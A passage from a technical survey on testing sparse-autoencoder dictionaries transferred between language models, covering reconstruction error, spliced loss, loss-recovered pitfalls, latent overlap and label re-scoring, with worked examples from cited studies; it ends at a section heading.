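Reconstruction error and downstream loss are the easiest tests to run on a transferred dictionary because they need no labels and only a few passes through the target model. Reconstruction error measures how far the dictionary's output is from the target's real activations. Downstream loss measures how well the target predicts text when its later layers receive that output instead. Both are worth running first, because a dictionary that fails them badly needs no further testing. But researchers compute both in several ways, some of which make a poor transfer look good.

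### Reconstruction error

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU}=\frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

The sums run over tokens, $h_i$ is the target's activation, $\hat h_i$ is its reconstruction, and $\bar h$ is the target's average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always returning the average. FVU has no upper limit, so explained variance ($1-\text{FVU}$), which many papers report, can be a large negative number for a very bad dictionary.

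In the toy example, a change of coordinates raised the squared error while every latent stayed the same, and it can raise FVU too. Over the two source activations $(3,0.5)$ and $(1,3)$, the squared errors add up to 0.75 and the squared distances from the mean to 5.125, so FVU is 0.15. In the target, these sums are 2.25 and 11.125, so FVU is 0.20. A slightly higher FVU in the target therefore doesn't prove that anything went wrong with the latents.

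The denominator also needs checking, because papers define it differently. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the formula above. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides by the average squared length of $h$ without subtracting the mean. Suppose the average activation has a squared length of 90, the variance around it is 10, and the dictionary's squared error is 5. Explained variance is then 50 per cent by the first definition and 95 per cent by the second. A dictionary that always returned the average activation would score 0 per cent by the first and 90 per cent by the second.

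Rescaling the activations can matter even more. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports an FVU of 0.011 for an official dictionary on Gemma 3 1B, with only about 11 active latents per token. The paper's own dictionaries for the same model, trained on activations with every coordinate rescaled to unit variance, had an FVU of 0.367 even with 64 active latents. This is probably because a few coordinates with enormous values make up most of the raw variance, and a handful of latents can reproduce them. An FVU of 0.011 would then be little evidence that the dictionary reconstructs the other coordinates well.

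### Splicing the dictionary into the target

FVU counts all errors of the same size equally, although some affect later layers strongly and others barely affect them. Lieberum and colleagues therefore use the loss after splicing as their main measure and FVU as a secondary one. Their residual stream dictionaries raise the loss more than their dictionaries for single attention or feedforward sublayers, at roughly the same FVU. They suggest this is because everything the later layers receive passes through the residual stream, so a small error there does more harm.

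The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a text and the token positions to splice and score.
2. Run the target unchanged and record its loss, $L_{\text{clean}}$.
3. Run it again on the same text. At the dictionary's layer, replace each chosen $h$ with $\hat h$, let the remaining layers continue, and record $L_{\text{spliced}}$.
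4. Run it a third time with $h$ replaced by zeros or by the average activation, and record $L_{\text{abl}}$.
5. Repeat step 3 with a native dictionary that has about the same number of active latents.

Two summaries come out of this:

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{spliced}}-L_{\text{clean}},\qquad \text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{abl}}-L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{abl}}-L_{\text{clean}}}$$

The loss gap $\Delta L$ is the increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction is spliced in. Loss recovered rescales this gap so that 100 per cent corresponds to the intact model's loss and 0 per cent to the ablated model's.

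Lieberum and colleagues use 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and leave out padding, start-of-text and end-of-text tokens. Tests on short snippets understate the error, because squared error rises steeply over the first few tokens of a sequence and then keeps rising slowly in the residual stream. The loss gaps also varied with subject matter. They were smallest on formulaic mathematics and largest on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because the dictionaries were trained mostly on English text. The test text should therefore resemble what the target model will process.

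A few tokens are outliers, with activations many times larger than the rest. In their 2024 experiments on base and chat models, Kissane and colleagues excluded every activation above a norm threshold. This removed 0.19 per cent of tokens in Mistral-7B, of which 63 per cent were start-of-sequence tokens and the rest were newlines and paragraph symbols. Putting the outliers back raised the base dictionary's mean squared error in the chat model from 1,327 to 724,350, but the loss gap rose only from 0.10 to 0.14.

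Explained variance fell only from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent, which is oddly mild for an error of 724,350. The native dictionary's figures imply a total variance of about 3,400, and $724{,}350/3{,}400$ would be an FVU of more than 200, so the published score can't be the pooled ratio defined above. It was probably an average of per-token ratios, which limits the weight of any one outlier. A transfer report should state which version it uses and give results with and without outliers, since in real use every text will contain a start token.

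Chat models receive text with markers around the user's and the model's turns, so testing a dictionary on plain web text doesn't measure how well it works on chat-formatted text. For instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues trained native dictionaries on web documents wrapped in the chat format. They skipped the tokens that open the user's turn, because these are identical in every document and their activations have very large norms. They then had the model write 1,024 responses and tested the dictionaries on those.

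**Active latents.** A dictionary that uses more latents per token usually reconstructs better, so a fair comparison between the carried and native dictionaries should use similar numbers of active latents. Lieberum and colleagues train each dictionary at several levels of sparsity and compare whole curves. In a carried dictionary, the number can drift because a shift in the activations pushes latents above or below their thresholds. This drift is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't occur in TopK dictionaries because their number of active latents is fixed.

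### Mistral-7B and the problem with loss recovered

Kissane and colleagues trained one dictionary on the base version of Mistral-7B and another on the chat version, both at layer 16, and spliced each dictionary into both models. They used text from the Pile, a large public collection of web and book text, and excluded outliers.

| Dictionary from | Spliced into | Active latents | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss gap | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
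|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 1.51 | 1.63 | 0.12 | 98.7% | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 0.28 | 96.8% | 52.6% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 0.08 | 99.0% | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 98.9% | 60.9% |

In the base model, the carried dictionary more than doubles the loss gap and loses 15 points of explained variance. Loss recovered hardly moves. The reason is the ablation loss, which is 10.37 in every row:

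$$\frac{10.37-1.63}{10.37-1.51}=\frac{8.74}{8.86}=98.6\%,\qquad \frac{10.37-1.79}{10.37-1.51}=\frac{8.58}{8.86}=96.8\%$$

(The published 98.7 per cent comes from unrounded losses.) The scale spans 8.86 units of loss, so each percentage point equals 0.089, and an extra gap of 0.16 lowers the percentage by less than two points. Perplexity, $e^{L}$, shows the damage better. It is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. The intact base model has a perplexity of 4.5, its native dictionary raises this to 5.1, and the carried one raises it to 6.0.

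The floor is also so low that any dictionary preserving even the crudest information about the text will be far above it. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability produces a loss of $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.37$. The ablated model does this, as expected, because its later layers have no constant terms and turn a vector of zeros into more zeros.

If a more sensible floor had a loss of 4, loss recovered would be $2.37/2.49$, or 95 per cent, for the native dictionary and $2.21/2.49$, or 89 per cent, for the carried one. The two scores now differ by six points instead of two, though neither the dictionaries nor the loss gaps have changed. Replacing the activation with its average is one possible floor, but this also does a lot of damage in the residual stream. It's simpler to report the raw loss gap next to the native dictionary's and treat loss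 recovered as a supplement.

Kissane and colleagues concluded that the dictionaries transfer surprisingly well, and the table supports them for the usual direction of reuse, from base to chat, where the gap rises from 0.08 to 0.10. But neither row compares the dictionaries at equal sparsity. From base to chat, the transferred dictionary uses 126 latents and the native one uses 101, so part of the transferred dictionary's low loss may come from the extra latents. In the other direction, the transferred dictionary uses fewer latents than the native one, which may account for some of its poor result.

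The same problem with the floor appears on chat text. The researchers had the chat model answer about 50 instructions, always choosing its most likely next token, and spliced the dictionaries in on the answers. The model's loss on its own answers is only 0.16. The base dictionary raises this to 0.49 and the native one to 0.46. Loss recovered is above 97 per cent for both, even though the loss has roughly tripled. The base dictionary does nearly as well as the native one here, but neither preserves the model's predictions very well.

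### When splicing lowers the loss

Splicing in a dictionary can also improve the loss, in which case the loss is a poor measure of fidelity. On Qwen 1.5 0.5B's chat model, Kissane and colleagues found a loss gap of 0.43 for the native dictionary and only 0.24 for the one carried over from the base model, even though the native dictionary explained more of the variance (76.1 per cent against 59.2).

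A plausible explanation for the carried dictionary's better loss is that it undoes some of the fine-tuning, which someone studying the chat model would want to keep. The chat model predicts web text worse than its base model does, with a loss of 2.99 against 2.29. The carried dictionary can only write directions that it learned from the base model, so it may pull the chat model's activations back towards the base model's and improve the model's predictions of web text.

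On the user's half of a conversation, which chat models don't learn to predict during fine-tuning, the same transferred Qwen dictionary also lowered the loss, by 0.51. Wang and colleagues found that splicing dictionaries into the early layers of a diffusion language model could lower its loss even without transfer.

The remedy is to compare the target's next-token predictions with and without the splice, using the KL divergence from the previous section. This measures how far the splice moves the predictions from the target's own, whether or not those were correct. The KL divergence is never negative, and a splice that turned a chat model back into its base model would increase it.

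### Where the transfer fails outright

Gemma v1 2B is the failure case in Kissane and colleagues' experiments. The base dictionary, spliced into the chat model, had 219 active latents, compared with 60 for the chat model's own dictionary. It raised the loss from 3.13 to 10.12, with 25 per cent loss recovered and −1,499 per cent explained variance. The chat dictionary did worse in the base model. It had 6,928 of its 32,768 latents active and raised the loss from 2.11 to 98.30, whereas replacing the activation with zeros raised it to 12.45. Its loss recovered was −832 per cent.

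Any of the metrics would have detected this. Loss recovered is good for detecting total failure but poor for detecting milder failures, which most real decisions involve. The number of active latents was informative in both directions and is easy to record, since it needs neither a spliced run nor a native dictionary's loss.

### Instruction-tuned models since 2024

Lieberum and colleagues repeated the base-to-chat test with the much larger *Gemma Scope* release. On responses written by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, dictionaries from the base model raised the loss almost as little as native ones did, but they compared less well on FVU. Lieberum and colleagues propose that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it already had, and adds some chat-specific features that matter little for next-token prediction. A base-model dictionary that lacks those new features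 would have a higher FVU but nearly the same loss.

They offer this as speculation, but the arithmetic behind it is simple. Suppose fine-tuning adds a feature that matters on one token in a thousand, and losing it raises the loss by 2 on each of those tokens. The average gap then rises by 0.002, which the tables above could not show because they round to 0.01. If the feature makes the model refuse a dangerous request, it may be the one the dictionary's user was looking for.

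Wang and colleagues tested a different architecture, a diffusion language model called Dream-7B, which starts from masked tokens and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained dictionaries with identical settings on the base and instruction-tuned versions at six layers, then spliced both sets into the instruction-tuned version. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the dictionaries carried over from the base model gave nearly identical results to the native ones. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the carried dictionary had a clearly larger loss gap than the native one, and the difference was even larger on the model's own responses.

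This comparison is cleaner than the Mistral one because it uses TopK dictionaries and the researchers swept the same sparsity levels for both. It also limits how far the earlier results generalise, because Kissane and colleagues studied only middle layers. A dictionary that transfers there may fail near the output, where Wang and colleagues think instruction tuning changes the representation most, so a tool needs to be tested at the layer where it will run.

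### Pruned models: good reconstruction of a broken model

Pruning sets many of a model's weights to zero to reduce the resources needed to run it. Borobia and colleagues applied official dictionaries for two Gemma models, unchanged, to versions of those models pruned by two methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda removes weights based on both their size and how active their inputs are, so it tends to spare weights that the model uses. The table gives results with no pruning and with half of the weights removed.

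| Model | Pruning | FVU | Active latents | Perplexity of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

(The unpruned Gemma 2 perplexity is suspiciously high, which Borobia and colleagues put down to the short passages they used.)

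Within each model, FVU ranks the two pruning methods correctly, and the fall from 11.4 to 4.5 active latents under magnitude pruning is a clear sign that something changed. Across models, FVU is misleading. Wanda-pruned Gemma 3 has a low FVU of 0.024, but its perplexity has risen from 64 to 34,020, so it can no longer usefully predict text. Wanda-pruned Gemma 2 has a much higher FVU but is far less damaged.

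Borobia and colleagues conclude that people can keep using existing dictionaries on Wanda-pruned models up to 50 per cent sparsity. For Gemma 3, those dictionaries would accurately describe the activations of a model that doesn't work. Native dictionaries have the same problem. The FVU of the ones they trained on Gemma 3 itself improved from 0.367 to 0.241 as Wanda pruning increased to 60 per cent, perhaps because a broken model has simpler activations. They didn't splice the official dictionaries back in, but the clean run in step 2 would have shown that the model was broken before anyone looked at a reconstruction.

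They also tested whether the latents whose directions best survive pruning matter most to the model. They ranked a dictionary's latents by how closely each one's direction matched a direction in the pruned model's dictionary, then ablated the best-matched hundred and the worst-matched hundred one at a time. In unpruned Gemma 3, the average effect on the model's predictions was 0.695 for the best-matched latents and 0.696 for the worst-matched. How well a direction survived pruning therefore did not predict how much the model depended on it. Variance-based scores have the same limitation.

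### One dictionary for several models

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) mapped several models into a shared space of 3,072 dimensions and trained a single dictionary there, instead of carrying a dictionary from one model to the next. Each model had its own encoder into the space and decoder out of it. They fitted the space and the dictionary on four models, then added a fifth, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its encoder and decoder on unlabelled text. For comparison, they trained a native dictionary for each model with the same size, sparsity and amount of data.

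| Model | Loss gap, shared dictionary | Loss gap, native dictionary | Loss gap, zeros | Utility retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.268 | 0.090 | 4.823 | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.349 | 0.061 | 6.794 | 95.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.284 | 0.078 | 6.579 | 96.8% |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.189 | 0.082 | 8.682 | 98.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.398 | 0.128 | 4.485 | 93.8% |

"Utility retained" is the recovery ratio from the previous section, with the native dictionary as the ceiling and zeros as the floor. For OLMo it is $(4.485-0.398)/(4.485-0.128)$, or 93.8 per cent. Although utility retained is 93.8 to 98.8 per cent, the raw gaps are 2.3 to 5.7 times the native ones.

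The floor even affects the ranking. Llama has a smaller loss gap than SmolLM2 but a lower percentage, because replacing activations with zeros raises Llama's loss less. If OLMo had Falcon's floor of 8.682, its utility retained would be 96.8 per cent with the same dictionary. These percentages aren't comparable between targets unless the floors are similar. Whether the shared dictionary is good enough depends on the use. Someone comparing models may well accept an extra 0.1 to 0.3 of loss to get a common set of latents for five models, but that loss is a drawback for someone who wants the best description of one of them.

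OLMo also has the best FVU of the five models, 0.106 against 0.132 to 0.145 for the others, and the worst loss gap. This is partly because Kim and colleagues compute FVU in the shared space, after OLMo's encoder has compressed 4,096 dimensions into 3,072 and lost some information. FVU measured there doesn't include that lost information, or any effect the decoder has when it maps the dictionary's errors back into OLMo activations.

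Kim and colleagues also report the loss gap for the round trip through the shared space with no dictionary. For OLMo this gap is 0.043, even though the round trip explains just 73 per cent of the variance in its normalised activations. Most of the 0.398 therefore appears only when the dictionary is added. Anyone transferring a dictionary through a map can make the same split by splicing in the map's round trip alone, then the round trip with the dictionary, and then the native dictionary. A large gap at the first stage suggests a problem with the map, while one that appears only at the second suggests a problem with the dictionary or with how its errors pass through the decoder.

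### Models trained from different random starts

Independently trained models don't share coordinates. McCann's LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* (May 2026) and the accompanying paper, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), illustrate the consequences. They use two sets of models, and the models within each set share an architecture and training data but start from different random weights. One set is tiny transformers trained to check brackets, and the other is nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small public language model with a residual stream of width 512.

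A dictionary from one Pythia model failed on its siblings. Average explained variance ranged from −211 to 75 per cent depending on the layer, and it was negative from layer 2 onwards. McCann then fitted a rotation between each pair of models by the orthogonal Procrustes method:

$$R=\arg\min_{O^\top O=I}\;\lVert A_T\,O-A_S\rVert_F$$

$A_S$ and $A_T$ hold the source and target activations on the same text, one token per row, with the mean subtracted. $O$ may rotate or reflect but not stretch, so this map has less freedom than an affine map. After the rotation, the same dictionary explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance on Pythia. On the small models it explained 97.6 to 99.0 per cent, within 2.5 percentage points of what a dictionary explained in its own model.

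The rotations looked random, with an average distance of 31.99 between $R$ and the identity matrix, compared with an expected $\sqrt{2\cdot512}=32$ for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. This fits the earlier point that a residual stream's coordinates are largely arbitrary. Coordinates also drifted within one training run. Between an early and a final checkpoint of the same Pythia model, explained variance was −86 per cent without a rotation and 73 per cent with one, although McCann cautions that this is one pair of checkpoints at one layer.

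The main reconstruction result is believable, but another of the post's claims is inconsistent with it. McCann reports that, before any rotation, at least 98 per cent of latents at intermediate layers have a close counterpart in a sibling model's dictionary. On Pythia the average best cosine is 0.91 to 0.93. Separately trained dictionaries shouldn't match that closely if the two models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, because the best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.16.

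Even dictionaries trained on the same model usually agree much less. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026) finds that only 30 per cent of features are shared between seeds for a large dictionary on Llama 3 8B. McCann's figure is probably high because all the dictionaries started from the same initial weights and, trained on only about 65,000 tokens, didn't move far from them. McCann instead treats the match as a sign of shared features that the encoder fails to pick up. The failure without a rotation and the recovery with one don't depend on which explanation is right.

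The post also advises rotating steering vectors before moving them between models. That may be good advice, but the post's steering experiments used only unrotated vectors, so they are evidence of the problem but don't test whether rotation fixes it.

### What a good score is evidence for

McCann also ran a control that should be standard. On the small models, random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations had an explained variance of 94 to 98 per cent. The rotated activations scored 97.6 to 99.0 per cent, so any data with the right mean and covariance can get most of the score. If the noise scores 96 per cent, the carried dictionary 98 and the native one 99, recovery is 99 per cent measured from zero but 67 per cent measured from the noise score.

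McCann also recorded each latent's activity on the same tokens in the source and in the rotated target, and correlated the two. On Pythia, the average correlation rose from nearly zero before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. At most about half of the latents had a correlation above 0.5. So a dictionary can explain up to 99 per cent of the target's variance while many of its latents respond to different tokens than they did in the source. The source model's labels would be wrong for those latents. Korznikov and colleagues found the same weakness in artificial activations, without any transfer.

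Suppose the carried dictionary has a low FVU and a small loss gap, both close to a native dictionary's at equal sparsity. For the layer and kind of text tested, this shows only that its output stays near the target's activations and that the target predicts ordinary text about as well with it as with a native one. These results rule out a gross mismatch, such as the Gemma v1 failure, and justify using the dictionary as a starting point for further training. They don't justify reusing the source model's description of any single latent, or assuming that the target has learned nothing new because the dictionary doesn't show it.

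## Checking that dictionary latents keep their meaning

People usually reuse a dictionary for its labels. If a latent is labeled "references to legal contracts" in the source model, they want that description to hold in the target model. McCann's rotated dictionaries showed that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee this, so each latent's label needs to be tested separately.

A latent can change in several ways when it is transferred, and no single test detects all of them. It can activate in new contexts, or in the same contexts at a different strength. It can be dead, meaning that nothing in a large sample of text activates it. If its decoder column was transformed by a map, it can also respond to the same texts as before but write something different into the residual stream.

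| Test | New contexts | New strength | Dead latent | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of active latents on the same tokens | Detects | Only if the latent crosses its threshold | Detects | Misses |
| Correlation of activations | Detects | Misses a uniform rescaling | Undefined | Misses |
| Firing rate, and mean strength when active | Can miss | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| Fresh top-activating examples | Detects | Misses | No examples to collect | Misses |
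| Re-scoring the old label | Detects | Mostly misses | Nothing to score | Misses |
| Tokens the latent promotes | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects |

All but the last of these tests start by running both models on the same text, encoding the source activations with the source dictionary and the target activations with the transferred dictionary, and saving each latent's value before and after the threshold that determines whether it is active. None of the tests can find a concept that exists only in the target, because the dictionary has no latent for it.

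### Overlap of active latents

Let $A_S$ be the set of latents active at a token in the source and $A_T$ the set active at the same token in the target. Their overlap is the intersection over union:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A_S\cap A_T|}{|A_S\cup A_T|}$$

Suppose latents 3, 17, 42, 88 and 105 are active in the source, and latents 3, 17, 42 and 260 in the target. Three of the six distinct latents are shared, so the overlap is 0.5. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares original and altered prompts, also measures newly active latents separately from those that went inactive. The first fraction is $|A_T\setminus A_S|/|A_T|$, here 1/4, and the second is $|A_S\setminus A_T|/|A_S|$, here 2/5.

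Overlap is lower than the fraction of active latents that stay the same, because each replaced latent shrinks the intersection and enlarges the union. In a TopK dictionary with $k$ active latents, of which $n$ are shared, the overlap is $n/(2k-n)$. With $k=100$, an overlap of 0.5 means about 67 of the 100 latents are the same, and an overlap of 0.1 means about 18 are.

An overlap score needs a floor and a ceiling. Two random sets of 100 latents from a dictionary of 65,536 would share 0.15 latents on average, but some latents are active on a large share of all tokens, so a fairer floor is the overlap between a token in the source model and an unrelated token in the target. The ceiling is well below 1 because active latents are unstable even within a single model. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put nouns into a fixed sentence and then added adjectives in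 front of them, such as "yellow" before "shovel". The adjectives typically switched off between 20 and 60 per cent of the latents that had been active on the noun. Losing a third of the latents between two models therefore isn't alarming by itself.

### Good reconstruction from different latents

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured reconstruction and overlap on six pairs of base and chat models, covering two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries on the base models at three depths, using 2 billion tokens of web text, and reused them unchanged on the chat models. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token.

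The researchers varied the text and the model separately. Moving the base model from web text to chat conversations raised FVU by about 5 per cent, and moving from the base model to the chat model on those conversations added another 2 to 3 per cent. (The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases.) The total loss was 7 to 8 per cent, or about 9 per cent compared with native dictionaries. Most of the loss therefore came from the change in text. The native dictionaries were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, and longer training might have widened the gap. The loss was very small for the Qwen models, which the researchers attribute to the amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

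They then ran each base and chat model on the same 10 million tokens of web text and kept only the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share of tokens kept across models was 13 per cent in the early and late layers and 17 per cent in the middle layers. On these tokens, the overlap of active latents ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on the model and layer. The dictionaries still described the chat activations reasonably well. The squared distance from a chat activation to its reconstruction was 0.3 to 0.7 times its squared distance to the base activation. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing latents are active, which they call feature drift.

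Galichin and colleagues chose those tokens because the activations diverged, so low overlap is expected there and can't be generalised to the other 83 to 87 per cent. They also don't report how far overlap falls within one model after a comparable disturbance, as in the adjective test. Their result does show that a dictionary can describe a chat model well while using largely different latents on about one token in seven.

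Their case study on Gemma 2 2B shows what this means for someone reusing a latent. The researchers looked for latents in the base-trained dictionary that were more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's. They then took the top latents from each list and combined their decoder columns to get as close as possible to the chat model's refusal direction, which was again a mean difference.

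With 64 latents, the direction rebuilt from the chat list had a cosine of 0.51 with the true direction, compared with 0.34 for the one rebuilt from the base list. The two lists shared only 5 latents. The researchers then added each rebuilt direction to the chat model's activations on 100 harmless prompts. The chat-selected direction made the model refuse about half of them, while the base-selected direction never made it refuse more than 5 per cent, however many latents were used. The chat-selected direction also worked better in interventions that weaken refusal.

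The dictionary transferred, but "harmful request" latents picked out in the base model would have been the wrong ones to use in the chat model, even though the same dictionary contained better ones.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, a least-squares fit with cosine $c$ to its target has a component along the target of only $c^2$ times the target's length. If the researchers added the fitted vectors without rescaling, the component along the refusal direction was 0.26 of that direction's length for the chat-selected vector and 0.12 for the base-selected one. Part of the gap would then come from a difference in strength, which a comparison at equal side effect would remove. Second, the two lists come from different tokens, because a base model has no chat format. The researchers read the base activations at a line break after the instruction and the chat activations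 at the end of the chat template, so formatting could explain some of the mismatch between the lists.

### Has the concept changed, or only the threshold?

Low overlap can also come from tiny changes near a threshold. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks. He compared activations on held-out examples before and after fine-tuning, and did the same for the latents of public dictionaries trained on the starting model. The table gives the final cosine similarities at an early and a late layer, for dictionaries with 262,144 latents.

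| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Safety | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling (50 examples) | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for the lowest figure.)

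Chopra reads this as a large hidden change in meaning. There are more ordinary explanations, and the first is that vectors with a cosine of 0.96 can still be quite different. If they have equal length, they differ by 28 per cent of that length, since $\sqrt{2(1-0.96)}\approx0.28$. Activations also share a large average, which inflates the cosine. Suppose the squared length is 100 and the average activation contributes 90 of it in both models. A cosine of 0.96 means a dot product of 96, of which 90 comes from the average. The part that varies between tokens contributes the other 6 out of a possible 10, so its cosine is 0.6. The encoder subtracts a fixed vector, often close to the average, so it works mainly on this varying part. Chopra's formula doesn't subtract the average, so his comparison may exaggerate the contrast.

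Thresholds can lower the latent cosine further. These dictionaries use a JumpReLU, which keeps a latent's pre-activation (the encoder's score $w^\top h+b$) if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. For example, three latents with a threshold of 10 might have pre-activations of $(12, 11, 9)$ before fine-tuning and $(9, 11, 12)$ after, with a cosine of 0.97. The JumpReLU turns these into $(12, 11, 0)$ and $(0, 11, 12)$, with a cosine of 0.46 and an overlap of 1/3. The cosine drops because two of the three latents switch on or off, even though no pre-activation changes by more than 3.

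A change in the spread of the activations also changes firing rates. If a latent's pre-activations follow a normal distribution and its threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, the latent is active on 0.13 per cent of tokens. If the standard deviation grows by 10 per cent while the mean and threshold stay the same, the latent is active on 0.32 per cent, more than twice as many, even if the ranking of tokens by pre-activation is unchanged.

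The saved pre-activations make it possible to tell these cases apart:

1. Mark the tokens on which the latent was active in the source.
2. Compute the AUROC with which the target's pre-activations pick out those tokens.
3. On half of the text, choose a new threshold that makes the latent active as often in the target as it was in the source.
4. On the other half, compute the overlap between the tokens that activate the latent in the source and those that activate it in the target, with the old threshold and the new one.

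Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 tokens in the source model but only 400 in the target, all of them among the original 1,000. The overlap (intersection over union) is 0.4. The threshold can then be lowered until the latent is active on 1,000 tokens in the target. If 930 of those are original, the overlap is $930/1070$, or 0.87, so only the threshold moved and the old label still applies. If only 450 are original, the overlap is $450/1550$, or 0.29, and the latent now responds largely to something else. AUROC alone isn't enough for rare latents, because it can be 0.99 even when most of the tokens above the threshold are false positives.

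TopK dictionaries have no fixed activation threshold. A latent is active only if its pre-activation is among the $k$ highest at that token, so it can become inactive just because other latents' pre-activations rose. The same four steps work on the latent's pre-activations.

Chopra didn't run a test like this, so the fall in latent cosine he found could be either kind of change. Bolik and colleagues ran a rougher one in their adjective experiment. Among lost latents that had been detectable at earlier layers, about 80 per cent had a pre-activation near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. But they counted anything within one threshold of zero as "near zero", so with a threshold of 10, a latent that almost fired at 9.9 is grouped with one that was absent at 0.

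Chopra also reports that safety training disrupts more latents in early layers, with 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These counts follow from the method, which lists the ten most frequently switched latents for each direction of change that stands out statistically. There were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

### Following a single latent

Overlap per token describes the whole dictionary. A single latent can be checked by comparing the sets of tokens that activate it in each model, as in the threshold test, or by correlating its activations over all tokens. The correlation is 1 even if the target's activations are exactly double the source's, so the latent's firing rate and mean strength when active should be reported too. A monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed activation would need a new threshold after such a doubling, even though the latent's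 meaning is unchanged.

Rare latents need more text because a few changed tokens can lower their overlap substantially. If a latent is active on 20 tokens in the sample and 5 of them are replaced by others, its overlap falls to $15/25$. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which matches latents between two dictionaries by the tokens that activate them, notes that random sparse patterns routinely fall below an overlap of 0.1, so rarity alone makes latents look new. A useful baseline is the overlap with a random set of tokens of the same size.

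The next step is to read some text. Collect the examples on which the latent is most active in the target and compare them with the source's, but sample the weaker activations too, since a latent can keep its strongest examples and change everywhere else. Then test the old label with the automatic interpretability score, having the judge predict from the source's label which of the target's texts activate the latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) computes the score as the share of correct predictions over $M$ new sequences:

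$$\text{score}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf 1[\hat y_m=y_m]$$

Here $\hat y_m$ is the prediction and $y_m$ is what the latent actually did. With equal numbers of active and inactive sequences, guessing scores 0.5.

The old label should first be scored on the source model, because it may never have been good. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) found that published explanations vary substantially in reliability and filtered them before use. If the label scores 0.88 on the source and 0.60 on the target, a new label should be written from the target's examples and scored there too. If the new label scores 0.86, the latent is still coherent but its meaning has changed. If it also scores 0.60, the latent probably now mixes several meanings. To reduce the influence of any one judge, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one model to write explanations and another to score them, then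 swaps the roles.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a test that needs no label. A language model is given four texts that activate the latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. Chance accuracy is 20 per cent. All four activating texts come from the same tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths, so comparing scores across tenths can show whether the latent is coherent only when it is strongly active.

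Any of these scores can mislead without a baseline. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) follows a Gemma latent that is more active on incorrect code from the base model into the instruction-tuned one. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, falls from 0.821 to 0.772, and the paper takes this as evidence that the mechanism persists. But the models' pass rates on the programming benchmark were 29.9 and 38.4 per cent, so 70.1 and 61.6 per cent of programs were incorrect. If the test programs have those proportions, calling every program incorrect would give F1 scores of 0.824 and 0.762. The latent does about as well as this baseline in both models, and the fall in its F1 mostly tracks the fall in errors. Steering towards correct code is better evidence. It fixed 4.04 per cent of cases in the base model and 2.93 per cent in the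 tuned one, both significantly above chance.

### What the latent promotes

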